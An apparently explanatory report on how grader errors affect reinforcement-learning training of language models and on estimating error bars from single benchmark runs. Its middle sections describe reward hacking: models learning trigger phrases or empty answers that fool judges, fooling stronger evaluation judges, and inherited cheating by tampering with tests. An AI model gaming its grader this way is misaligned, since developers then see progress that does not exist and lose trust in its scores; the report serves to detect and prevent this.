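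Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. In a large group, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Their theory predicts that, as long as J is positive, training reaches the same final accuracy as with a perfect grader, but more slowly. At J = 0.5 it would take roughly twice as many steps.

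They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the test verdicts. Each setting had five training runs of 1,410 steps, and the table shows average pass@1 on 594 other problems. The untrained model solved about 12.8%.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
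| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts. The runs ended while the noisy models were still behind, so they do not show that noisy training eventually catches up. Many developers add a penalty for moving far from the starting model (a KL penalty). Rad and colleagues left this penalty out of the experiment, but their analysis shows that with it the final accuracy depends on J, so more steps would not close the gap.

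At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, which may be because the problems were hard. When most answers are wrong, false positives affect most of the group, while false negatives affect only the few right answers. For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, in groups of eight, the advantage of right answers is on average 2.25 higher than that of wrong ones with a perfect grader. This gap falls to 0.75 with 70% false negatives and to 0.60 with 70% false positives. For a problem that the model solves 87% of the time, the last two figures are reversed.

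### Errors in single answers and in whole groups

The harm from reward errors depends on more than how often they occur. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on 374 short Python problems with three tests each and used the share of tests passed as the reward. They flipped 10% of the test results in four patterns, with new errors each time a problem came up. The table gives the best score on 90 validation problems, graded without errors. Before training, Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 and GLM4 9B scored 0.609.

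| Results that flip together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for every answer in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors shared by a whole group did less harm than errors in individual answers, although most of these figures come from only one or two training runs. Group normalisation helps to explain the difference. If eight answers fail every test and all their rewards are flipped, all eight get full marks, but every advantage is still zero and the group adds nothing to the update. If only one answer's reward is flipped, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65. In a group with both good and bad answers, flipping every reward exactly reverses each advantage. With 10% of groups reversed, the average update keeps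 its direction and 80% of its size.

Later papers cite this study as evidence that training tolerates about 15% noise, but in its latest version Plesner and colleagues are more cautious, saying their results do not establish a general threshold. For Qwen3 8B with whole-group errors, the average score late in training was within 1 point of error-free training at every tested rate up to 20%, and 2 points lower at 30%. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. The 15% figure is also for the mildest kind of error in the table, which is redrawn at each encounter, so it is not a safe allowance for a grader that misjudges individual answers or repeats its mistakes.

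### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a and b, a formula can undo their effect on the average reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two such corrections. The backward correction replaces each observed reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b).

Suppose a wrong answer has an a = 10% chance of receiving a reward of 1, and a right answer has a b = 20% chance of receiving 0. The correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.29 and a reward of 0 to −0.14, so that rewards average exactly 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. It also adds variance, which becomes severe as a + b approaches 1.

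The forward correction requires only b, the share of right answers that are rejected. It gives accepted answers a weight of b and rejected ones a weight of b − 1, which are +0.2 and −0.8 in this example. The average weight is then 0 for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training steers the model away from wrong answers.

Neither correction works if the developer applies it before group normalisation. In the group with one false positive, the backward correction turns the rewards into 1.29 and −0.14, but normalising them gives +2.65 and −0.38 again. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected values directly to the update.

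In the hardest test, the false positive rate was 20%, and the false negative rate was 5% for answers in standard formats and 45% for answers in formats such as decimals. Identical answers always got the same verdict. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% across six mathematics benchmarks before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% after training with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

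Removing noise probably does not explain such a large gain. When error rates are constant, using uncorrected rewards only multiplies the average update by J. The update already points in the right direction, so the corrections can change only its size and variance. J was at least 0.35 in this test, so in theory the model should have improved somewhat even without a correction, but uncorrected training made it worse. The corrected runs also skipped group normalisation, which may account for part of the difference. This explanation fits the results of another test, in which the forward correction performed about the same when Cai and colleagues supplied a wrong value of b.

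### Test suites that accept the same wrong program every time

In training, a persistent fault in the grading consistently rewards particular wrong answers. If a test suite has only three tests and none covers negative numbers, a program that fails on negative numbers passes every time.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect in an experiment whose main tests were fixed in advance. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 Python tasks for 400 steps, five times under each of two conditions. The grader used the original tests, about three per task, in one condition and a separate set of about 105 tests per task in the other. Zhang then used the larger set to grade both groups of models on 292 held-out tasks.

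During training, the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the larger set of tests. On the held-out tasks, the models trained with the larger set scored only 0.20 points higher (95% upper bound: 0.75). A developer relying on training reward would have seen an improvement that did not exist, but the leak did little measurable harm to the model.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the larger set. About 48% were actually wrong, with a wide interval of 36% to 61% because the errors clustered in a few tasks. Although the larger set grades better than the original tests, most of the other failures came from faults in the larger set, such as tests that rejected correct code.

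Despite the leak, the share of false positives among rewarded programs did not grow during training. It could have grown, because in about 12% of groups where any program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so wrong programs received all the positive advantage. When right and wrong programs pass in the same group, they get the same advantage, so nothing favours the wrong ones. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and training seems to have preserved them without making them more common.

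Results for the leak were similar in two other small models, which also showed no growth in it over 800 training steps, though one of these experiments could easily have missed a modest rise. The evidence on individual tasks is less reassuring. On held-out tasks with leaky original tests, the Qwen model gained 1.6 points less when it trained on the original tests, while the difference for one of the other models was 1.4 points in the opposite direction. All three models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, so the study provides little evidence about whether a stronger model would learn to look for such gaps.

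### Errors that the model can influence

The harm from false positives depends mostly on whether a model can make them more likely by changing what it writes. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers at random, every wrong answer has the same expected reward, so the model can increase its expected reward only by answering correctly more often.

Suppose the grader accepts 90% of wrong answers that begin with a certain phrase and 5% of other wrong answers. If 1% of the model's answers begin with the phrase, an audit before training would find a false positive rate of only 5.9%. But a model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.62 without the phrase and 0.96 with it. Training will therefore make the phrase more common, and the false positive rate will rise towards 90%.

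A model can exploit a recurring fault most easily when one trick works on many items. To benefit from ten wrong entries in an answer key, it has to learn ten particular answers, but a persuasive opening phrase works on every item. The gaps in Zhang's test suites are like the wrong entries, because each task's tests accepted different wrong programs.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that this property affects training more than the overall error rate does. It describes experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a model trained on arithmetic problems with a sound grader reached a pass@1 of 85.6%. When the grader also accepted any answer containing the trigger word "python", pass@1 fell to 0.6%. When the trigger was instead an answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked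 only half the time.

Graders that nobody had sabotaged produced similar failures. Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge that readily gave high scores based on an answer's opening words, and 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

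Plesner and colleagues may have seen a milder case. They replaced the tests with a judge model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. They did only one training run with each judge and did not identify a particular trick that the trained model used.

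Training can reinforce a way of exploiting the grader only if the model happens to try it, so the same grader may be safe with one model and not with another. The grader's false negatives can also shape behaviour. In one of Egashira's experiments, a model learned to answer in Chinese because the grader rejected correct answers in English.

### Where the findings conflict

Some studies conclude that an imperfect grader is good enough, while others conclude that noisy rewards are destructive. Gupta and Joshi attribute much of this disagreement to different kinds of error. Lv and colleagues found that random flips on 40% of questions reduced a Qwen model's final score on MATH-500 only from 75.85% to 72.02%. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own typical mistakes, which lowered scores on five mathematics benchmarks by an average of 1.5 points at 10% noise and 9.8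 points at 100%. The forward correction did not help, even with the true error rates, because the errors depended on the question.

The kind of error does not fully explain the differences in results. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped at random, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points under random noise, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed number of passes over the data, with a KL penalty but without clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the result under noise by about 6 points, so part of the loss may come from the training method.

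Advice on how to choose a grader also conflicts. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner and colleagues recommended prioritising precision (the share of accepted answers that are right), and that Rad and colleagues recommended maximising J. In the latest version of their study, Plesner and colleagues no longer claim a general preference. When they tested unequal error rates, swapping the false positive and false negative rates left the distribution of advantages unchanged in most groups, so the test could not show which error was worse.

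### Random rewards that appeared to help

If a grader ignores the answer, J is zero and training should drift without improving the model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported an exception. Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

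There are three competing explanations. The original one is clipping, which stops training from pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a set proportion, typically 20%. A token at 10% reaches that limit at 12%, while a token at 90% never reaches it, because 20% more would be 108%. Random rewards can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this included reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well on these problems.

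Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model did so for 3.8%. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that strong models from any family can improve under random rewards. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

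A gain over a frozen control is not enough evidence that a reward works, because training may have improved the model for reasons unrelated to the reward. To check this, a developer needs a second model trained in the same way on random rewards. In the Qwen experiment, training on random rewards reproduced about three quarters of the gain. Gupta and Joshi also recommend testing more than one model family and using benchmarks newer than the model.

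### Fine-tuning on answers that passed once

A simpler method is to sample many answers, keep those that the grader accepts, and train the model to imitate them. Rejected answers are left out of training, so a false negative only removes a training example, though it may also skew the data towards formats the grader accepts more often. False positives are more serious because the model learns to copy them.

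The share of kept answers that are wrong depends heavily on the problem's difficulty. The table assumes a grader that accepts every right answer and a random 5% of wrong ones.

| Model's success rate on the item | Wrong answers among those that pass one check | Wrong answers among those that pass two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 31% | 2% |
| 1% | 83% | 20% |

Sampling more answers makes this worse for the hardest items. If the model can never solve an item, the chance of getting at least one accepted answer is 34% with eight attempts and 96% with 64. A developer who keeps one accepted answer per item would add a wrong one whenever this happened.

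Filtering also makes random grading errors permanent, because a wrong answer that the grader accepts once stays in the dataset and is used in every epoch. In reinforcement learning, these errors tend to cancel because the grader judges new answers in every round. Grading the filtered dataset again takes little compute and removes most of the wrong answers accepted by chance, but not those the grader accepts every time.

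Luck in the model's answers is less of a problem than luck in the grading. A model that solves an item one time in ten may still write a sound solution that time, and that solution is worth training on. On a multiple-choice question, however, a model can guess the right letter after bad reasoning, and the grader, which checks only the letter, will reward it.

Even a few bad examples can affect later training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Khalifa and colleagues, who fine-tuned six models on a set of examples, 1.2% of which showed the model cheating by tampering with its tests. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Without the fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their performance levelled off. Keeping only the examples whose solutions really worked, rather than those that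 earned a reward, removed the inherited cheating.

### Checking answers more than once

Repeating a check reduces random errors. If a grader errs 10% of the time in each direction, J is 0.8. A majority of three independent checks errs 2.8% of the time, which raises J to 0.94. By the rule that training time is proportional to 1/J, this saves about 15% of the steps. The two extra checks are worthwhile if they add less than about 18% to the cost of a step, which is likely for quick tests but not for an expensive judge.

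Model judges often share weaknesses, so using several may add little over using one. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Rechecking only the rejected answers suits graders that rarely accept wrong answers but often reject right ones, as rule-based mathematics graders do. In one audit, 38.5% of rejected answers were correct. Cai and colleagues used a small model called TinyV to recheck answers that a rule had rejected, and estimated b for the forward correction from its verdicts. Suppose the rule accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and TinyV accepts 6 of 60 rejected answers chosen at random. About 60 of the 600 rejected answers are then right, so b is about 60/460, or 13%.

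The table shows average pass@1 over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Rule alone | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Model judge alone | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Rule, with rechecked rejections | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
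| Same, with forward correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

Rechecking alone was worse than the plain rule for three of the four models, but the study that introduced TinyV reported gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points from rechecking. False positives on hard items could explain a loss. Suppose the rule rejects 20% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, while the second grader misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Rechecking raises J from 0.80 to 0.88. But on an item that the model solves 10% of the time, almost half of the rewarded answers are wrong after rechecking, and the lead of right answers, J/σ, falls from 2.95 to 2.25. On an item that it solves 60% of the time, the lead rises from 1.60 to 1.82. A developer should therefore measure the second grader's false positives on hard items before using it.

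### Removing items and evaluating the result

Developers should repair or remove training items with flaky tests or unstable graders, as they would for a benchmark. They should keep items that the model solves only some of the time, because the model learns the most from them. In Rad and colleagues' formula for a perfect grader, a model improves about 4.6 times as fast on an item it solves half the time as on one it solves 10% of the time.

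To find tests that always accept the same wrong program, Zhang sampled 16 answers per task from the untrained model, took the answers that passed the original tests, and calculated the share that failed the larger set. This share predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of the false positives came from 18 of the 250 tasks, so repairing a few test suites can remove much of the problem.

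The final evaluation needs a better grader than the one used in training, as well as held-out items. If a model has learned a phrase that fools its judge, the phrase will also fool that judge on new questions. Zhang's design avoids this by grading every model with the larger test set, whichever tests it trained on. Choosing a checkpoint also needs the better grader, since the training grader would give the highest score to the checkpoint that exploits it best.

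Checking the grader once before training is not enough, because the model's answers change during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both of the grader's error rates on the model's answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the training reward. If the reward keeps rising while the trusted score stalls or falls, the developer should read the newly rewarded answers. A stronger model used as the trusted grader can have the same weakness as the training grader. In one study, models trained against reasoning judges also learned to fool the stronger judge meant to evaluate them.

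## When runs cannot be repeated

Most of the methods described so far require running a benchmark more than once. Sometimes a second run is too expensive, or the model, the test or the people involved are no longer available. A developer can still calculate an error bar from a single run, and can use data from other systems, partial reruns or saved answers to supply some of the missing information.

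### Why a second run may be impossible

Some evaluations cost too much to repeat in full. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were all still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and four other models settled none. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), this benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, while all attempts with Astra, including later ones outside the official rules, cost over $220,000. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes another set of open problems, where each problem is run four times and each attempt is limited to a million tokens of output.

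Competitions and private benchmarks often limit how many times a team may submit. The limit stops teams from fitting their systems to the hidden items, but it also stops them from averaging over runs.

If a provider retires or changes a model, developers can no longer run the old version alongside a new candidate. Outside evaluators may also have only brief access to an unreleased model. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, had a limited period in March 2026 to evaluate an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, as The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports.

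An agent that forecasts an election or answers a real customer cannot try again under the same conditions. In a benchmark of unsolved problems, each new solution also leaves fewer problems for comparing future models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026. Later models may learn those solutions in training, and Epoch AI suggests comparing such models only on conjectures that were still open when their training data ended.

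Trials with people are especially hard to repeat. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks with or without AI models. The trial took 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants who have practised for eight weeks are no longer novices, so a repeat would need new people, and the AI models would probably have changed by then. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance and fixed their analysis plan before they learned which group was which.

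| Reason | What the developer can still repeat |
|---|---|
| Cost or duration | A random part of the run |
| Capped submissions | Runs on similar items of the developer's own |
| Retired or changed model | Grading of its saved answers |
| Live environment or one-time event | Runs in a recorded copy of the environment |
| Trial with people | Grading and analysis of the recorded results |

### The error bar from one run

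Suppose one run of the 500-item example gives 300 passes and 200 failures. With passes scored as 1 and failures as 0, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the standard error is √(0.24 / 500), or 2.19 points. This is the correct total error even though the system attempted each item only once, because the spread of scores across items reflects both hard items and bad luck on easier ones.

For the same reason, a developer with only one run cannot separate the two kinds of noise. In the example, run noise is 1.41 points and item noise is 1.67, but the developer would know only that neither exceeds about 2.19. The developer can still use that figure as a cautious estimate of how much the score would vary if the system attempted the same items again.

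For a paired comparison of two systems, the standard error in McNemar's test is about √(a + b) / N, where a + b is the number of items that only one system solved and N is the total number of items. It likewise includes the run noise of both systems and the noise in the gain from the choice of items.

These formulas become unreliable when there are few items or few passes. Astra's two successes in 68 attempts on the Erdős conjectures give a score of 2.9% with a standard error of 2.0 points, so the usual 95% interval would start below zero. An exact binomial interval, which contains the success rates compatible with that result, runs from 0.4% to 10.2%. For a model with no successes in 68 attempts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but the model's true success rate could be as high as 4.3%.

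The scores are also weak evidence that Astra would beat one of the other models on more conjectures of this kind. Astra has two wins and no losses in a paired comparison, and a fair coin would produce that result a quarter of the time. But these were open problems, and Wang argues that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. The chance of success seemed close to zero beforehand, so a single success is strong evidence of what the model can do. Claims about how often the model succeeds, or how it compares with another, still have to meet the usual statistical standard.

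### When the error bar is too small

The single-run formula assumes that items are independent. If they come in families, such as several questions about one passage, the results within a family tend to rise and fall together. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which allows for this:

1. Subtract the overall average from each item's score.
2. Add up the results within each family.
3. Square each family's total and add the squares.
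4. Take the square root and divide by the number of items.

Suppose the average score is 60% and a system solves all five items in one family. Each item scores 0.4 above the average, so the family's deviations sum to 2 and it contributes 2² = 4 to the variance calculation. If the items were unrelated, they would contribute only 5 × 0.4² = 0.8. If the 500 items consisted of 100 such families, each solved completely or not at all, the standard error would be 4.90 points instead of 2.19, the same as for a benchmark of 100 unrelated items.

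The size of the correction depends on the benchmark. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and Miller found that accounting for clustering raised its standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. The method requires the developer to know which items belong to the same family, and it is unreliable with only a handful of families.

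In paired comparisons, the developer should apply the same steps to the differences between systems. The Erdős set may also contain a family, because seven of its conjectures concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which all pairwise sums differ). Adamczewski and Bloom say that a single insight might settle all seven, although that would surprise them.

An error bar also does not account for anything that affects the whole run. If a slow server reduced the example system's success rate from 60% to 57% for a day, the standard error would still be about 2.2 points, but the interval would be centred on the wrong value. No analysis of the spread between items could reveal this, because every item was tested on the slow server.

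The Erdős run had a fault of this kind. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testing software used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every attempt's cost from its stored token counts and excluded one disproof that had cost $405.

The correction was possible because the error made the budget too large. An attempt that failed with more money would also have failed with $300, so only the successes needed checking. If the budget had been too small, it would have been impossible to tell from the records which failures would have become successes with the full amount. The correction is still imperfect, because Astra's budget tool showed about $140 remaining when it had actually spent $300, and the model might have worked differently with an accurate figure.

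When a developer has an old score for a retired model, rerunning a third model can help detect changes in the testing conditions, provided that it was first tested at the same time as the retired model and can still be run unchanged. Using the change in its score to judge the retired model's old score assumes that the new conditions affect the two models equally. This method can detect only large changes, because with run noise of 1.41 points, the difference between the third model's two scores has a standard deviation of 2.0 points.

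### Too few long tasks

Repeated runs are little help when the main problem is a shortage of suitable items. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR models the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

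where h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It then finds the values of h and β that best fit the model's results.

METR launches six runs of each task, which takes one to two weeks including restarts and checks for cheating. Six runs already remove most of the luck from individual attempts. On tasks close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. Run noise therefore makes up at most a third of the variance with one attempt per task, and at most about 8% with six.

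Long tasks are scarce. In January, METR (2026) counted 31 tasks of eight hours or more in a set of 228, and it had measured human completion times for only five of the 31. METR (2026) added in a March note that no task is longer than 30 hours.

METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder. The top of that interval is much longer than the longest task, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

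METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing random sets of task families, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks. It considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty. When it left out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A group of five tasks accounted for almost all of this change.

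Adding new tasks reduced the uncertainty much more than rerunning the old ones could have. METR reports that after it increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

The intervals do not include errors in the task lengths, which are the same on every run. METR calculates that about 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length. One correction for these errors would reduce the time horizons of leading models by about 30%, but the true reduction could be between 0% and 60%.

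### Borrowing and pooling information

Many leaderboards publish total scores without results for individual items. Readers can then use Wang's rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. For scores of 60% and 63% on a 500-item benchmark, this gives a standard error of 2.19 points, so the 3-point lead is 1.4 standard errors.

The rule assumes the two systems are like the pairs Wang studied, and Wang describes some exceptions. When models score close to chance on a multiple-choice test, their results are nearly independent, which makes the standard error up to 1.4 times as large as the rule gives. Two results on SWE-bench Verified were also exceptions because they came from a system that used a fixed filter instead of generating new answers.

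A developer can also use an estimate of run noise from a similar system that somebody has run several times. This assumes that the two systems are about equally consistent, which may not be true. Among the configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the noisiest had about 2.5 times as much run noise as the quietest on the same 500 tasks.

If a change should help on several benchmarks, the developer can run each benchmark once and combine the results. Wang recommends expressing each difference in standard errors, adding them, and dividing the sum by the square root of the number of benchmarks. A change that leads by 1.2 standard errors on each of four benchmarks has a combined lead of 2.4 standard errors (4.8 / 2). The benchmarks must be independent, and the developer must choose them before seeing the scores.

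A hierarchical model pools information by estimating results for many systems, tasks or people together. It pulls each estimate towards the group average, most strongly where there is little data. The simplest form of pooling gives every member of the group the same value. METR tried this with β, the steepness of its success curve, and found that a single β for all AI models predicted results on unseen task families better than a separate β for each model. This suggests that the separate estimates mostly added noise.

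Pooling helped Hong and colleagues because only nine of their 153 participants completed the main sequence of tasks. The ratio of the two groups' completion rates had a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. A hierarchical model that used results from all five tasks narrowed the interval to 0.69 to 2.35, which still includes 1, the value for no difference. The model assumes that the effect of AI assistance is similar enough across tasks for results on one to inform the estimate for another. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

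Developers cannot estimate some quantities from single runs, even with pooling. Buran and Čadek's hierarchical model includes a term for extra variation between attempts at the same task. With one attempt per task, that term does not affect the predicted results, so developers have to estimate it from systems with repeated runs.

### Repeating part of the work

Rerunning a random subset of items can separate run noise from item noise. In the 500-item example, a second attempt at 100 random items would change about 20 verdicts, give or take four. Half of that 20% gives the average within-item variance, 0.10, give or take 0.02. Subtracting this from the total variance of 0.24 leaves 0.14 for differences between items. The run noise for the full benchmark is then between 1.3 and 1.5 points. This estimate takes a fifth as many new attempts as another complete run.

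The developer must choose the subset at random and test it under the original conditions. If items come in families, Miller recommends drawing whole families. A partial rerun can also reveal a serious fault in the first run. With 100 items, however, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so a small fault would go unnoticed.

The extra attempts at the Erdős conjectures are a less controlled partial rerun. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Astra settled problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, each time for less than $300. These were the two conjectures it settled in the official run. It settled three others in some attempts, but each of those successes cost more than $300. The official score therefore probably contains little run noise, and most of the uncertainty about other conjectures comes from having only 68 items.

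This evidence is imperfect because the extra attempts used different budgets and agent settings. Counting every conjecture that Astra settled in any attempt gives five out of 68, or 7%, compared with the official 3%. Epoch AI does not treat the larger figure as a benchmark score. It is closer to pass@k with a larger budget, so comparing it with another model's single attempts would be unfair.

Grading saved answers again costs less than repeating the runs, but it reveals only variation or mistakes in the grading. Human reviewers at METR check suspicious runs and correct the scores if a model cheated. These checks require complete records of what the model did, so developers should save transcripts, files and token counts even if they expect to need only the score.

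For questions that the model answers without first writing out its reasoning, Miller suggests replacing the pass or fail mark with the probability the model gives the correct answer. This removes run noise without reruns. In the 500-item example, it would reduce the total standard error from 2.19 to 1.67 points. The method does not suit agents, whose success depends on a long series of actions, and many providers do not reveal the probabilities.

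Partial credit can also reduce noise, because scores between 0 and 1 vary less than passes and failures with the same average. The developer should calculate the variance directly from these scores, because the formula p(1 − p) is correct only for right-or-wrong items. Miller notes that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models misapplied the formula to fractional scores, which makes error bars too wide.

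Partial credit is a good substitute only if partial progress predicts complete success. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the group with AI assistance was ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps, but slightly fewer of its members completed the main sequence. A developer who needs finished work should therefore report completion as well as progress.

### Accepting or refusing a 3-point gain

A developer who can run a test only once should decide, before seeing the result, how large a lead to require. Suppose the test has 500 items, the incumbent scores 60% and the candidate scores 63%. The developer requires a lead of at least 1.64 standard errors, which an equally good candidate would reach about 5% of the time. If only the total scores are known, Wang's rule gives a standard error of 2.19 points and a required margin of 3.6 points. The candidate leads by 3 points, so the developer should reject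 it.

Results for individual items may change the decision. The table shows three ways in which the candidate could gain 15 items overall.

| Items only the candidate solved | Items only the incumbent solved | Relationship between items | Standard error | Lead in standard errors | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 42 | Unrelated | 2.0 points | 1.5 | Refuse |
| 20 | 5 | Unrelated | 1.0 point | 3.0 | Accept |
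| 20 | 5 | 50 families of ten, with 16 of the wins split equally between two | 2.3 points | 1.3 | Refuse |

In the second case the systems disagree on only 25 items, so a lead of 15 is unlikely to be luck. The third case has the same totals, but most of the lead comes from two families. The candidate may be much better at those two kinds of item and no better at the rest.

The required margin should depend on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose the true effects of the developer's earlier changes averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the standard error is 2.19, a measured gain of 3 points then implies an expected true gain of about 1.4 points and an 82% chance that the candidate is better. That may justify a free prompt change that the developer can easily reverse, but not a switch to a model that costs twice as much to run. The developer should set a stricter margin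 for that kind of change before the test.

The developer should also calculate beforehand whether one run is likely to detect a real improvement. With a standard error of 2 points, a candidate that is truly 3 points better would pass the 1.64 threshold only about 44% of the time. One that is truly about 5 points better would pass 80% of the time.

In one of Miller's examples, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 questions, even with no run noise and a paired comparison. Adding the run noise from another of his examples raises this to about 3,900 questions with one attempt at each. If the available test is much too small, it may be better to save it for a larger change.

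The developer should do all earlier work on cheaper items to avoid wasting a one-time test. METR chooses its agent software and fixes technical faults on a small development set, then moves to a separate test set. The cheaper items are a good substitute if systems evaluated on both them and the final test rank in a similar order on each. The developer should then run only one candidate on the final test, because choosing the best of several there would bring back the winner's curse.

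If the lead is large enough, one run of each system can support a claim that one system is better on average, but it cannot show how dependable either system is, which items a new version has started or stopped getting right, or whether one training method is better than another.

A failed attempt is weak evidence that a system cannot solve a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Astra completed two to five attempts at 56 of the 63 Erdős conjectures it never settled. Even five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 45% on a conjecture.

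Small differences in rank are similarly uncertain. The error bars on METR's time horizons extend by about a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because models tend to succeed on the same tasks, but METR (2026) still sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.
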